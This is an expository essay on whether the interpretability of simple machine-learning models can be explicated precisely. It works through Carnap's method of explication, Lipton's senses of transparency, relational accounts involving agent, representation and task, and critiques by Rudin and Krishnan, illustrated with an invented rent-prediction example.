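# Can the interpretability of simple models be defined precisely?

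## What is a simple model, and what is an explication?

Roughly speaking, a machine learning model is interpretable if people can understand how its outputs depend on its inputs. Researchers usually give the same few simple models as examples: linear models, small decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and additive models. They usually contrast these with deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions and can have millions of adjustable numbers or more.

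Simple models are much older than the debate about them. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) recount in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that Gauss and Legendre used linear regression at the start of the nineteenth century. Work on decision trees and rules goes back to the middle of the twentieth. Molnar and colleagues count the lack of a definition of what makes these models interpretable among the field's open problems. They point out that researchers can measure how well a model predicts by computing its error on test data, but have no agreed way to compute how interpretable it is.

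### Three kinds of model

The models come from supervised learning. A developer starts with example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a list of input values and yᵢ is the corresponding output. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters until the model computes a function f whose outputs f(xᵢ) are close to the yᵢ, as measured by a loss function such as the average squared error. Finally, the developer checks f on examples not used in the fitting, because a function can match its training data perfectly and still do badly on new data. This mapping f from inputs to outputs is called the predictor function.

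Take the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, with two inputs: floor area in square metres and distance from the city centre in kilometres. (The numbers are invented.)

A **linear model** has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ

The intercept β is the output when every input is zero, and each weight wᵢ is the amount by which the output changes when Xᵢ goes up by one unit. The learning algorithm estimates all of these numbers from the data. For the flats, suppose the result is

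rent = 300 + 12·area − 20·distance

A flat of 80 square metres that lies 3 km out then gets 300 + 960 − 60 = 1,200.

A **decision tree** asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. To grow one, the algorithm searches through every input and every possible threshold for the single split that most reduces the error, divides the data there, and repeats the search inside each part. Afterwards it prunes the tree, which means that it collapses splits that add more size than accuracy. What remains is a partition of the input space into regions R₁, …, Rₘ, with one fixed output cᵢ for each region, usually the average of the training outputs that fell into it. As a formula:

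f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ)

Here I is 1 if x lies in the region and 0 otherwise, so only one term contributes to the sum. The rent tree gives 800 if the area is at most 50. For larger flats, it gives 1,250 if the distance is at most 5 and 1,000 if it is more, so the 80-square-metre flat at 3 km gets 1,250. One can also write this tree as a rule list, a sequence of if-then rules in which the first one that applies determines the output: if area ≤ 50, then 800; otherwise, if distance ≤ 5, then 1,250; otherwise 1,000.

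A **generalized additive model** (GAM), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, loosens the linear model. It swaps each weight for a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

Each fᵢ can be nonlinear. In a rent GAM, the curve for area could climb steeply up to 40 square metres and then flatten out, while the curve for distance is a straight line. If every curve is a straight line, the GAM is a linear model. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes the standard fitting procedure, backfitting, which fits the first curve while holding the others fixed, then the second, and so on, and repeats this cycle until the curves stop changing.

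GAMs and linear models are additive, which means that each input contributes separately and the output is the sum of the contributions. The rent tree is not additive because it contains an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

| Area (m²) | Distance (km) | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | 1,200 | 1,250 |
| 80 | 8 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 3 | 960 | 1,250 |
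| 45 | 3 | 780 | 800 |
| 45 | 8 | 680 | 800 |

In the linear model, increasing a flat's distance from 3 km to 8 km lowers the predicted rent by 100, whatever the flat's size. In the tree, the same change lowers the predicted rent by 250 for a large flat and doesn't affect it for a small one.

### Replacing a vague concept

Most people who work with such models would call both rent models interpretable, but most would struggle to say exactly what they mean. Many useful words are hard to define exactly. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method for dealing with such words, which he called explication. It replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, for a stated purpose.

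Carnap's standard example is *fish*. The word used to cover whales, which was good enough for everyday purposes. Biologists wanted a concept that supports general statements about animals, so they replaced the everyday concept with one that Carnap calls *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Explication* gives a more recent example, the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. It kept eight of the nine accepted planets and excluded Pluto.

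The work has two stages. In the first, one says informally which use of the word is at issue and collects cases where it plainly applies or plainly does not. In the second, one lays down explicit rules for the replacement. Carnap then judges the replacement by four requirements, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Similarity.** People must be able to use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter. Differences are allowed, even large ones, if they buy something.
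- **Exactness.** The rules for the new concept should leave fewer cases undecided.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should figure in many general statements. For interpretability these might be theorems about classes of models, or findings about how people perform with them.
- **Simplicity.** Among candidates that do about equally well on the rest, take the simplest.

The criteria of exactness and similarity are less clear-cut than they look. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that the new concept *piscis* need not be any less vague than the old concept *fish*. It is preferable because it draws the line in a more useful place. Brun therefore weakens the exactness criterion, requiring only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old. On similarity, Brun argues that no general rule about overlap between the two concepts will work, and that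 whoever gives the explication has to write down in advance which features of the old concept must be kept.

Brun illustrates explication with the concept of hardness, and his example is a good pattern for interpretability. The mineralogist Friedrich Mohs in effect replaced "x is harder than y" with "x scratches y and leaves a visible mark". The replacement covers only minerals and only resistance to scratching, not bending or breaking. It is comparative, so it orders minerals without assigning a quantity to each. Any adequate explication must also make diamond harder than most other minerals and talc not hard at all. The test has small defects (some minerals scratch more easily on one face than on another), but mineralogists accept them because it is easy to use and works across the whole range. Someone who wants to explicate interpretability must likewise choose which things the concept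 covers, which sense of the word matters, and whether to aim for a yes-or-no concept, an ordering or a number.

### How this differs from looking for necessary and sufficient conditions

The more traditional way to define a concept is to look for individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions that match how the word is already used. Such an analysis is right or wrong, and one clear counterexample refutes it. An explication has no correct answer in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap stresses that one concept can have several explicata at once, for different contexts or purposes.

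Carnap's work on confirmation shows why it can be useful to give one term several explicata. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is now probable, or only that it is more probable than before. Mixing the two meanings leads to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other, and giving each meaning its own explicatum avoids this. Whether "interpretable" also combines several concepts is disputed, and some critics doubt that there is anything to define.

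An explicatum may well have necessary and sufficient conditions of its own. "Cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate," for example, lists three. The person who proposes the new concept chooses its conditions and does not have to find them already present in ordinary usage.

Another reason to prefer the looser method for interpretability is that people speak of models as more or less interpretable, whereas a yes-or-no definition needs a cut-off. Everyone agrees that small trees qualify, but a strict definition would have to count a tree with, for instance, twelve leaves as small but not one with thirteen. Räz grants that one could call a model interpretable if and only if it reaches some degree d of interpretability. But this requires a single scale for all models and a principled reason for choosing d, and Räz doubts that either exists.

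The standard objection to explication comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise only because the original wording was confused. The objection still has force in particular cases. For example, the botanical concept of a berry includes bananas and aubergines but not strawberries, which makes it no help to a cook. Similarly, a definition of interpretability could be exact and easy to compute but fail to capture what people wanted when they asked for a model they could understand. The similarity requirement guards against this only if someone has said beforehand what the definition is for.

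### Understanding, and two tests of it

Interpretability seems to be about someone understanding something, so it is usually explicated in terms of understanding. On this view, a highly interpretable model is one that people can understand to a high degree. Philosophers of science have written a good deal about understanding, and Räz draws on that work.

Understanding a model is different from using it to understand the world. For example, the rent formula gives a rent of minus 60 for a flat of 20 square metres, 30 km from the centre. A person who can anticipate this result understands the model very well, even though the model is wrong about flats. Räz sets aside the question of understanding the world and asks how far people can understand the predictor function as a whole, which he calls functional interpretability.

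So far this only replaces one vague word with another. Räz next says that people understand a function to the extent that they grasp it, but "grasp" is no clearer unless something observable counts as evidence of it. A feeling of having understood is not reliable evidence. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, cite psychological studies in which people regularly overestimated how much they understood. They add that in practice people judge another person's understanding by asking questions and checking whether the answers are right, rather than by looking into that person's mind.

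This literature offers two tests of grasping. The first, from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, is whether a person can foresee qualitative consequences without calculating. In de Regt's later wording, which *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses, a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations". The condition is sufficient, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible in some other way. It also allows for how the theory is represented, which matters for models too. Someone may see at a glance from a drawing of the rent tree that distance makes no difference to small flats, but miss it in the formula with the I's.

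Kuorikoski and Ylikoski test understanding by whether a person can make correct counterfactual inferences, that is, say what would happen if things were different. In the linear model, for example, the person might work out what the 80-square-metre flat would cost at 8 km, or how much extra floor area makes up for one more kilometre (20/12, or about 1.7 square metres). Understanding comes in degrees, which they measure by the number and precision of the what-if questions a person can answer correctly. Number cannot be quite right as it stands, since a person with one short rule can answer infinitely many questions about the linear model. They do say that some inferences matter more than others, but a usable measure would have to specify which.

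Both rent models easily pass both tests, at least for a reader comfortable with a formula or a diagram, but the tests are not equivalent. A person may know that rent rises with area and falls with distance, and so pass the qualitative test, without being able to say by how much. Conversely, a person may pass the counterfactual test by calculating the answers without grasping the general pattern. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski count pen, paper and computer as part of whoever does the understanding. On a generous reading, anyone can then answer a what-if question about a neural network by changing the input and running the network again, so the test no longer distinguishes the network from the rent formula. Their account does require more than this, including a sense of how a model's behaviour shifts as its assumptions change, but anyone applying the test to machine-learning models still has to say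 which aids are allowed.

### The clear cases

Diamond and talc fixed the ends of the hardness scale. Interpretability has fixed points too, and researchers agree on them fairly widely:

- A constant function, such as "every flat costs 950", is as interpretable as a model can be.
- Linear models with a few inputs and trees with a few splits are highly interpretable.
- Additive models with a few inputs keep a good part of the linear model's interpretability, since one can plot each curve separately.
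- Within one class, interpretability falls with size. A tree with hundreds of splits is less interpretable than the rent tree, and a linear model with hundreds of inputs is less interpretable than the rent formula.
- Deep neural networks, in their usual form, come out low.

The fourth point rules out defining interpretability by model class alone. Molnar and colleagues say that deep trees, and linear models with hundreds of features and complex interaction terms, are no longer very interpretable. Räz explains this for trees by noting that a tree that can grow without limit can match any finite set of data exactly, however complicated the function behind the data. If nobody can understand that function, a tree that stands in for it is not interpretable just because it is a decision tree.

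An explication may depart from ordinary usage on one of these cases, as biologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish, but it must then include an explanation of what the change gains. Where usage is unsettled, as it is on whether the rent formula is more interpretable than the rent tree, a definition may rank the two either way or not at all.

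## Is there one concept to explicate?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that "interpretable" covers several distinct ideas that should be separated before they are defined, as Carnap did with two uses of "confirms". Lipton noticed that machine-learning papers often called a model interpretable without saying what that meant. He considered whether the papers shared an unwritten definition, or whether the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined.

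### Transparency, in three senses

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which come after training and can be useful without showing how the model works. He then identifies three senses of transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The rent formula needs two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, and the rent tree needs at most two comparisons, so both are simulatable. Lipton points out that for larger trees, the idea can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 questions, far more than anyone can keep in mind, but working out the rent of one flat requires answering only ten of them.

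A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The two weights in the rent formula can be explained as euros per square metre and euros per kilometre. The intercept is harder to explain because, taken literally, 300 is the rent of a flat with no floor area in the exact city centre. The leaves of the tree are easier to describe, for example as "larger flats within 5 km".

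Algorithmic transparency is a property of the procedure that produced the model. If a developer fits a linear model by minimising the average squared error, that error forms a bowl over the possible weights. As long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others, the bowl has a single lowest point, and one can prove that the fitting ends there. There is no such proof for tree-growing. People can follow the algorithm step by step, but it chooses one split at a time, so it may miss a better tree that begins with a worse split.

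The original rent formula is transparent in all three senses, but small changes can remove any one of them. Suppose the developer adds 398 more plainly labelled inputs, such as the number of windows and the age of the boiler. Each weight still has an obvious meaning, but nobody could work through the whole sum in a reasonable time.

Now suppose instead that the developer hands over two columns of numbers, labelled only Z₁ and Z₂, with the formula

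rent = 300 − 4·Z₁ + 16·Z₂

This formula is as easy to calculate as the original. Z₁ is area plus distance and Z₂ is area minus distance, so for the flat of 80 square metres at 3 km, Z₁ = 83 and Z₂ = 77, and the formula gives 300 − 332 + 1,232 = 1,200, as before. The two formulas agree on every flat. But a sum of square metres and kilometres means nothing to anybody, and the coefficient of Z₂, 16, is not the price of anything.

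Finally, suppose an estate agent writes the original formula by feel. One can run it and explain its parts, but cannot know what the agent would write after seeing next year's rents.

| Version of the rent formula | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fitted to data | yes | yes | yes |
| 400 labelled inputs, fitted to data | no | yes | yes |
| Z₁ and Z₂, fitted to data | yes | no | yes |
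| Original, written down by feel | yes | yes | no |

The Z version and the agent's version compute the same function as the original. Decomposability therefore depends on how the function is represented, and algorithmic transparency depends on how it was found.

Lipton uses these distinctions to challenge the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks. He accepts the claim for algorithmic transparency. But linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, while networks usually work on raw or nearly raw inputs. A developer may therefore have to give up decomposability to get algorithmic transparency.

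Post-hoc explanations include captions, pictures of what a network responds to, and comparisons with similar cases. A letting agency could tell a tenant that a flat rents for 1,200 because three similar flats nearby do, even if a neural network had set the figure. Lipton observes that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since the way people make decisions may differ from the way they explain them. He also warns that such explanations can mislead. For example, universities have attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was discrimination.

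### Does the variety show that the concept is ill-defined?

The reasons for wanting interpretable models vary as much as the senses of the word. Lipton's list includes trust, clues about causes, confidence that a model will work under new conditions, information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. This variety is weak evidence that there is more than one concept. Temperature is a single quantity, even though people measure it for purposes as different as baking bread and treating a fever. Lipton also sees a common feature in the reasons, which is that people ask for interpretability when accuracy on test data leaves out something that matters in use.

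The disagreement between the table's columns is more serious, because the same model is interpretable in one sense but not in another. Engineers face a similar problem with hardness, which they measure by scratching a material, pressing a point into it or bouncing a weight off it. These tests can rank materials in different orders, but each is exact enough to use, and nobody concludes that the concept of hardness is confused. Interpretability may likewise need several explicata, which Carnap's method allows. Similarly, Lipton says that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first fix a specific definition.

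Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, seeks a middle course between a single notion of interpretability and indefinitely many. He classifies kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning someone wants to explain and which parts are used to explain it. One person may want to explain a single output using the trained model, while another may want to explain general properties of the predictor function using the model and its training procedure. This classification is finer than a division into transparency and post-hoc explanation. For instance, a person may have full access to a model's parameters without knowing how it was trained.

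The classification also narrows the question about simple models. When people call the rent formula interpretable, they usually want to use it to understand the predictor function. Algorithmic transparency is then irrelevant, because it concerns how the model is fitted. Simulatability and decomposability both remain relevant, and they still give different answers about whether the formula in Z₁ and Z₂ is interpretable.

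### Separating explanation from interpretation

Some of the confusion might come from treating "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) try to distinguish them, and begin by claiming that neural networks are already explainable.

Erasmus and colleagues argue from four established accounts of scientific explanation. In the best known, explaining something means deducing it from true premises that include at least one law or law-like statement. For the rent of 1,200, the premises are the formula and the flat's two measurements. For a neural network's classification, they are every weight, the input values and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class. They sketch such an explanation for an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Written out in full, it would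 have an enormous number of premises, but it would still be a deduction. They argue that complexity does not invalidate explanations that cite statistical laws, causes or mechanisms either.

Complexity does threaten understanding, which depends partly on the person. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as something one does to an explanation to get a more understandable one. One way is to cover fewer cases. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, one can say that for positive inputs the output equals the input. Another way is to approximate a complicated function with a simpler one, such as a small tree. A third is to switch to an equivalent form, such as rewriting −4·Z₁ + 16·Z₂ as 12·area − 20·distance. This helps because a person can understand one of two equivalent forms and not the other.

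Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this separation "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model were already explainable. People who try to make a network interpretable want to understand the network, and they usually don't have an existing explanation that they want to improve. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing and to explicate both in terms of understanding.

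An explication can legitimately stipulate a meaning, so the objection has to be that this choice departs from usage without enough benefit. The separation does have some benefit, because it makes clear that a trade-off between accuracy and "explainability" is really one between accuracy and understanding. But one can make that point without giving "interpretation" a new meaning.

The account has a further drawback for simple models. The rent formula trivially counts as interpretable because the explanation it provides is already understandable. Erasmus and colleagues offer no theory of why the formula is more understandable than a list of network weights, which is the question at issue. They acknowledge that one can use their framework only after deciding which features of an explanation produce understanding.

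### Can there be a general definition?

According to Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Murphy claims in his textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2023) that no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Molnar, in the *Interpretability* chapter of his own textbook, says only that the concept is difficult to define mathematically. He offers two verbal definitions instead, one about how well a person can understand the cause of a decision and one about how consistently a person can predict the model's result. These definitions differ, since a letting agent who has seen enough outputs may predict the next one without knowing what produces it.

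Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a reason for the same kind of doubt. She holds that interpretability is specific to a domain, so there can be no all-purpose definition. For her, an interpretable model is usually one whose form the developer has constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. One such constraint is monotonicity, which here means that the predicted rent must never go down when only the flat's area goes up. Both rent models satisfy it, but only the formula satisfies another constraint, additivity. For data in tables, sparsity (using few inputs or rules) is often a good measure of interpretability, which Rudin connects with how few things people can hold in mind at once. It isn't a good measure in other domains, and for complex ones she suggests models that base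 their predictions on similar past cases.

This view is attractive because each constraint can be exact. A developer can write monotonicity as a condition on the function and check it without first defining understanding. But the view must also explain why these constraints belong together. Being useful to someone is not enough, because an accurate neural network is useful to someone too. Some constraints also bring little understanding. If a developer forces a network with millions of weights to be monotone in area, people who know this know only one fact about an otherwise obscure function. Rudin allows for this by placing models on a spectrum from lightly constrained ones to fully transparent ones, where people understand how all the variables are jointly related. But that spectrum looks like a general notion of interpretability, stated in terms of understanding, and the constraints look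 like ways of moving along it.

She also infers too quickly from "domain-specific" to "no all-purpose definition". No number of milligrams is safe for every drug and every patient, but a pharmacologist can still write one definition of a safe dose, with variables for the drug and the patient. A definition of interpretability could have variables for the user and the task.

Barbiero and colleagues propose a definition of roughly this form, in which a function is interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning from a translation of the inputs, arrives at the translation of the function's output. They think research on interpretability is ill-posed because it lacks a definition that can guide the design of models. In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) concede that being able to predict the output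 is not enough, and hypothesise that four formal conditions together pick out the models interpretable to a given user.

Whether this contradicts Murphy depends on what "universal" means. If it means a formula that computes a model's degree of interpretability from the model alone, he is probably right, and Barbiero and colleagues don't offer one, since their definition also refers to the user. If it means one rule that applies to every model once someone has specified the user, their proposal is at least a candidate, though it may fail. To justify "never", Murphy would have to rule out all such rules, including those nobody has written down yet, and the fact that domains differ doesn't rule them out.

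### Doing without the concept

In *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that the search for a definition is a distraction. First, she says, "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, and without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property correctly defines it. Second, she argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and can often get that in other ways. She thinks people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem, and she recommends framing the discussion around those goals where possible.

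Suppose a city worries that a model predicts rents that are too high for flats in poor districts. An auditor can run the model on 10,000 flats, compare the predictions with the actual rents and break down the errors by district. This doesn't require seeing the formula, and it works equally well on a neural network. Lipton makes a similar point that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing.

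Some benefits that people credit to interpretability come from something else. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, and she calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A model with three inputs would largely avoid this problem even if it were secret, so it is clearer here to ask for fewer inputs than for interpretability.

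Beisbart and Räz give two replies in defense of the concept. One is that interpretability may be valuable in itself, because it is closely tied to understanding, which many people count among the ultimate aims of science. They admit that this argument is incomplete, because scientists want to understand only phenomena worth studying. Few people would want to understand a rent model for its own sake.

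Their other reply is that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. A person could in principle list everything they will ever need and pursue each item separately, but money is useful largely because nobody can write that list. The comparison suits simple models well. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have been dangerous. Test data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Someone who already suspected asthma could have found it by varying that input, as Krishnan's auditor would. In a small linear model, a person who suspected nothing could still see a negative weight next to "asthma".

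Rudin's work on failures in New York City's electrical grid supports the same conclusion. The data included free-text repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and then reprocessing the data. It's hard to see how they could have stated "find these errors" as a goal in advance. This is one researcher's account of one project, and it doesn't show that interpretability is always worthwhile, but Krishnan's recommendation doesn't work well for this kind of use.

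One can also accept that interpretability is only a means and still keep the word. The forum post *EIS II* does this by counting as interpretability any insight that helps people learn or do what they want with a model, including the fact that it handles 85% of the data correctly. This definition is too broad here. One can measure the accuracy of both the rent formula and a deep network, so the definition gives no reason to call one more interpretable than the other.

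None of these replies answers Krishnan's first argument, because a concept can be useful for many purposes and still have no precise meaning. Erasmus and colleagues reply that other solutions to her problems are no reason to give up on a definition, but this doesn't show that the concept has a precise meaning either. The better answer is that one can test a definition of a concept without having a finished account of it. Biologists could judge a new concept of fish by how it classified salmon and whales. Similarly, a measure that ranks a tree with hundreds of splits as more interpretable than a constant function is wrong, whatever interpretability turns out to be. But such clear cases don't settle whether the formula in Z₁ and Z₂ is interpretable. It is as good as the original for calculating rents but nearly useless for explaining to a tenant what an extra square metre costs.

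## Interpretable to whom, for what, and in which part?

Whether a model is interpretable depends on what someone wants to do with it, as with the formula in Z₁ and Z₂. It also depends on who that person is and how they see the model. We can add these to the claim "M is interpretable" one term at a time.

### Adding the missing terms

Two formulas can compute the same function and still differ in what people can do with them. The claim must therefore include a representation R, which is the formula, table, tree or plot in which people see the model M.

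It also needs an agent A. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity as relative to an agent, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies his definition to machine learning. On this definition, a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the agent could cite to explain what the system does.

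A formula can be opaque to an agent and still interpretable, because interpretability depends on what the agent could come to know or do. For example, a person who has never seen the rent formula knows none of its elements but could learn them all in a minute. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, for systems whose relevant elements an agent cannot come to know, given limited time, money and computing power. A definition of interpretability has to state such limits too, as part of the description of A.

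With a task T and a degree d, the claim becomes:

*M, shown in representation R, is interpretable to degree d for agent A with respect to task T.*

An example using the linear rent model shows why each term matters. A tenant and a statistician each have five minutes and a pencil. The tenant can put numbers into a formula and read a map, but never rearranges equations or tries extreme values. The statistician habitually does both. One task is to calculate the rent of an 80-square-metre flat at 8 km, to the euro. The other is to find an error in the model, which is that it gives some flats a negative rent. The model is presented as a formula and as a plot with area on one axis, distance up to 40 km on the other, and a line for every 200 euros of rent, like the height lines on a hiking map.

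| Agent | Representation | Task | Succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | formula | calculate the rent | yes |
| Tenant | formula | find the negative rents | no |
| Statistician | formula | find the negative rents | yes |
| Tenant | plot | find the negative rents | yes |
| Tenant | plot | calculate the rent | no |

The tenant uses the formula to get 1,100 but never sees a negative rent, because the tenant tries only ordinary flats. The statistician sets the formula to zero and finds that the rent is negative when the distance exceeds 15 + 0.6·area, which is 27 km for a flat of 20 square metres. The plot shows this region as a corner below the zero line. But the flat at 8 km lies between the lines for 1,000 and 1,200, and nobody could tell 1,100 from 1,090 by eye.

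The model matters as well: neither person could calculate a rent in five minutes from the version with 400 inputs.

"Yes" and "no" simplify what is a matter of degree. One could instead count how many of 20 rents the tenant gets right, or measure how long the tenant takes, as researchers do when they test people. A score on one task does not convert into a score on another. If a tenant gets 19 of 20 rents right but finds only one of four errors, combining the two scores requires deciding how much each task matters.

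People who call the rent formula interpretable rarely mention any of this. They presumably have in mind a numerate adult, the usual notation and ordinary questions. This may also explain why some cases are clear, since their verdict is the same for almost any reasonable choice of agent and task. The rule "every flat costs 950" is clearly interpretable because anyone who can read can predict its outputs. A large neural network is clearly not, since nobody can predict its outputs by looking at its weights. The formula and the tree are harder to rank because the answer changes with the agent and task.

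### Which part does the agent want to understand?

A task always concerns some part of machine learning, and "the model" can mean several of these parts. Räz distinguishes five such parts. In the rent example, the system in the world is the housing market, the data sampled from it are the records of past rents, the predictor function maps flats to rents, the model that computes this function is the formula with its numbers (or the tree with its splits), and the optimisation procedure fits that model.

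He combines these parts into interpretability types, which are classified by what is explained and what does the explaining. He borrows the idea from mathematics, where one states which sets a function maps from and to before saying what it does. The type narrows down where to look for an explanation but does not determine it.

| Question about the rents | What does the explaining | What it explains |
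|---|---|---|
| Why is this flat's rent 1,200? | the model | one output |
| How does the function treat unusual flats? | the function, run on new inputs | the predictor function |
| Why does the tree split at 50 square metres? | the data and the training procedure | the model |
| What drives rents in this city? | the data and the predictor function | the housing market |

Only the last question is about the world. The types also show that the common claim that people affected by a decision don't care about a model's inner workings is ambiguous. Räz points out that they may not want the inner workings explained but may still want an explanation of the output that draws on them. A tenant who asks about the 1,200 has no interest in the weights themselves, but the best answer is 300 + 960 − 60.

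Zednik classifies the questions differently, following the neuroscientist David Marr. What-questions are about which outputs go with which inputs, how-questions about the steps in between, where-questions about the hardware that carries out those steps, and why-questions about what in the environment makes the behaviour appropriate. Zednik illustrates why-questions with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the pictures correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud. Discovering this requires relating the network's behaviour to things outside the network, such as the weather.

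The rent formula answers both the what-question and the how-question, since it describes the function and gives a recipe for computing it. In a neural network, the recipe is available but gives people little idea of the function. Similarly, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates behavioural interpretability, which studies inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies internal mechanisms. For small linear models, the two hardly differ. But no formula alone answers the why-question. One also has to know, for instance, that Z₁ is area plus distance and that people in this city pay more to live near the centre.

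In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a running program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. In one of her examples, cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were meant to compute, but did not know that the code departed from it until they ran the same model in both and compared the results. The comparison uncovered coding errors that their field had not noticed.

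Suppose the letting agency's computer gives a rent of 10,572 for the flat of 80 square metres at 3 km. The formula and the code are correct, but a clerk has entered the area in square feet, as 861. A tenant who knows the formula can see that something is wrong, but needs a record of the run to find out what. Printing a simple formula gives people functional transparency but not the other two kinds.

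Creel also objects to defining transparency by whether a person can trace a calculation from input to output. Some inputs take a short path through a program that is otherwise impossible to follow, and she asks whether a program would count as transparent if people could trace only the path that ends at once in an error message. Similarly, a tree might assign 800 to every flat of at most 50 square metres and send larger flats through hundreds of further questions. The tenant of a small flat could follow the whole calculation for that flat and still know almost nothing about the tree. A definition therefore has to specify whether the task concerns one output or the whole function.

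Understanding the whole function seems better, but someone who has a complete description of it may not draw the conclusions that the description entails. Räz notes that a complete description of the predictor function entails the answer to every question about what it would do with other inputs, and that for a linear model with few variables, one can simply give that description. The tenant in the first table, for example, has the complete formula but doesn't find the negative rents it entails.

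### Roles, audiences and ends

The tenant and the statistician are invented examples. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) offers a systematic way to find the agents who matter, by listing the roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. In the rent case, the creators are the developers who fitted the model, the operator is the clerk who types in the flat's details, and the executor is the manager who uses the output to set the rent. The decision-subject is the tenant, the data-subjects are earlier tenants whose rents went into the training data, and an examiner is a city official who audits the agency.

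People in different roles have different goals. Creators want to improve the system, while decision-subjects may want to challenge or change a decision. These goals can conflict. For example, a lender may worry that applicants who understand its risk model will game it. The roles can also overlap, and Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a system recommends a treatment.

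They define interpretability as the degree to which an agent gains and can use the information a system provides about its decisions and workings. This definition includes access, so if the agency keeps the rent formula secret, the formula is no more interpretable to the tenant than a neural network would be. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) uses Rudin's distinction between systems that are black boxes because they are proprietary and systems that are too complex for any human to understand. Publishing the formula solves only the first problem. To explicate what makes simple models special, it is better to leave out access and ask what the agent could do after seeing the model in representation R.

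A person's role is a rough guide to what they need. Zednik matches operators with what-questions, creators with how- and where-questions, and most others with why-questions, but acknowledges that people in the same role differ in background and training. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such schemes conflate expertise with needs. Creators are usually the experts and need detail to find faults, but an auditor with much less expertise might want the same detail. The relational form separates the two by placing expertise in A and needs in T.

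A means-end approach to explanation separates them similarly. It starts from a general principle of rational inquiry, that people ought to adopt the means that further their epistemic ends. Anyone who wants to explain a model therefore has to say what they want to explain, to whom, and for what further goal before choosing a method. The same tenant may ask why the rent is 1,200 and later, out of curiosity, how the agency fitted the model. These questions call for different answers even though the tenant's role has not changed.

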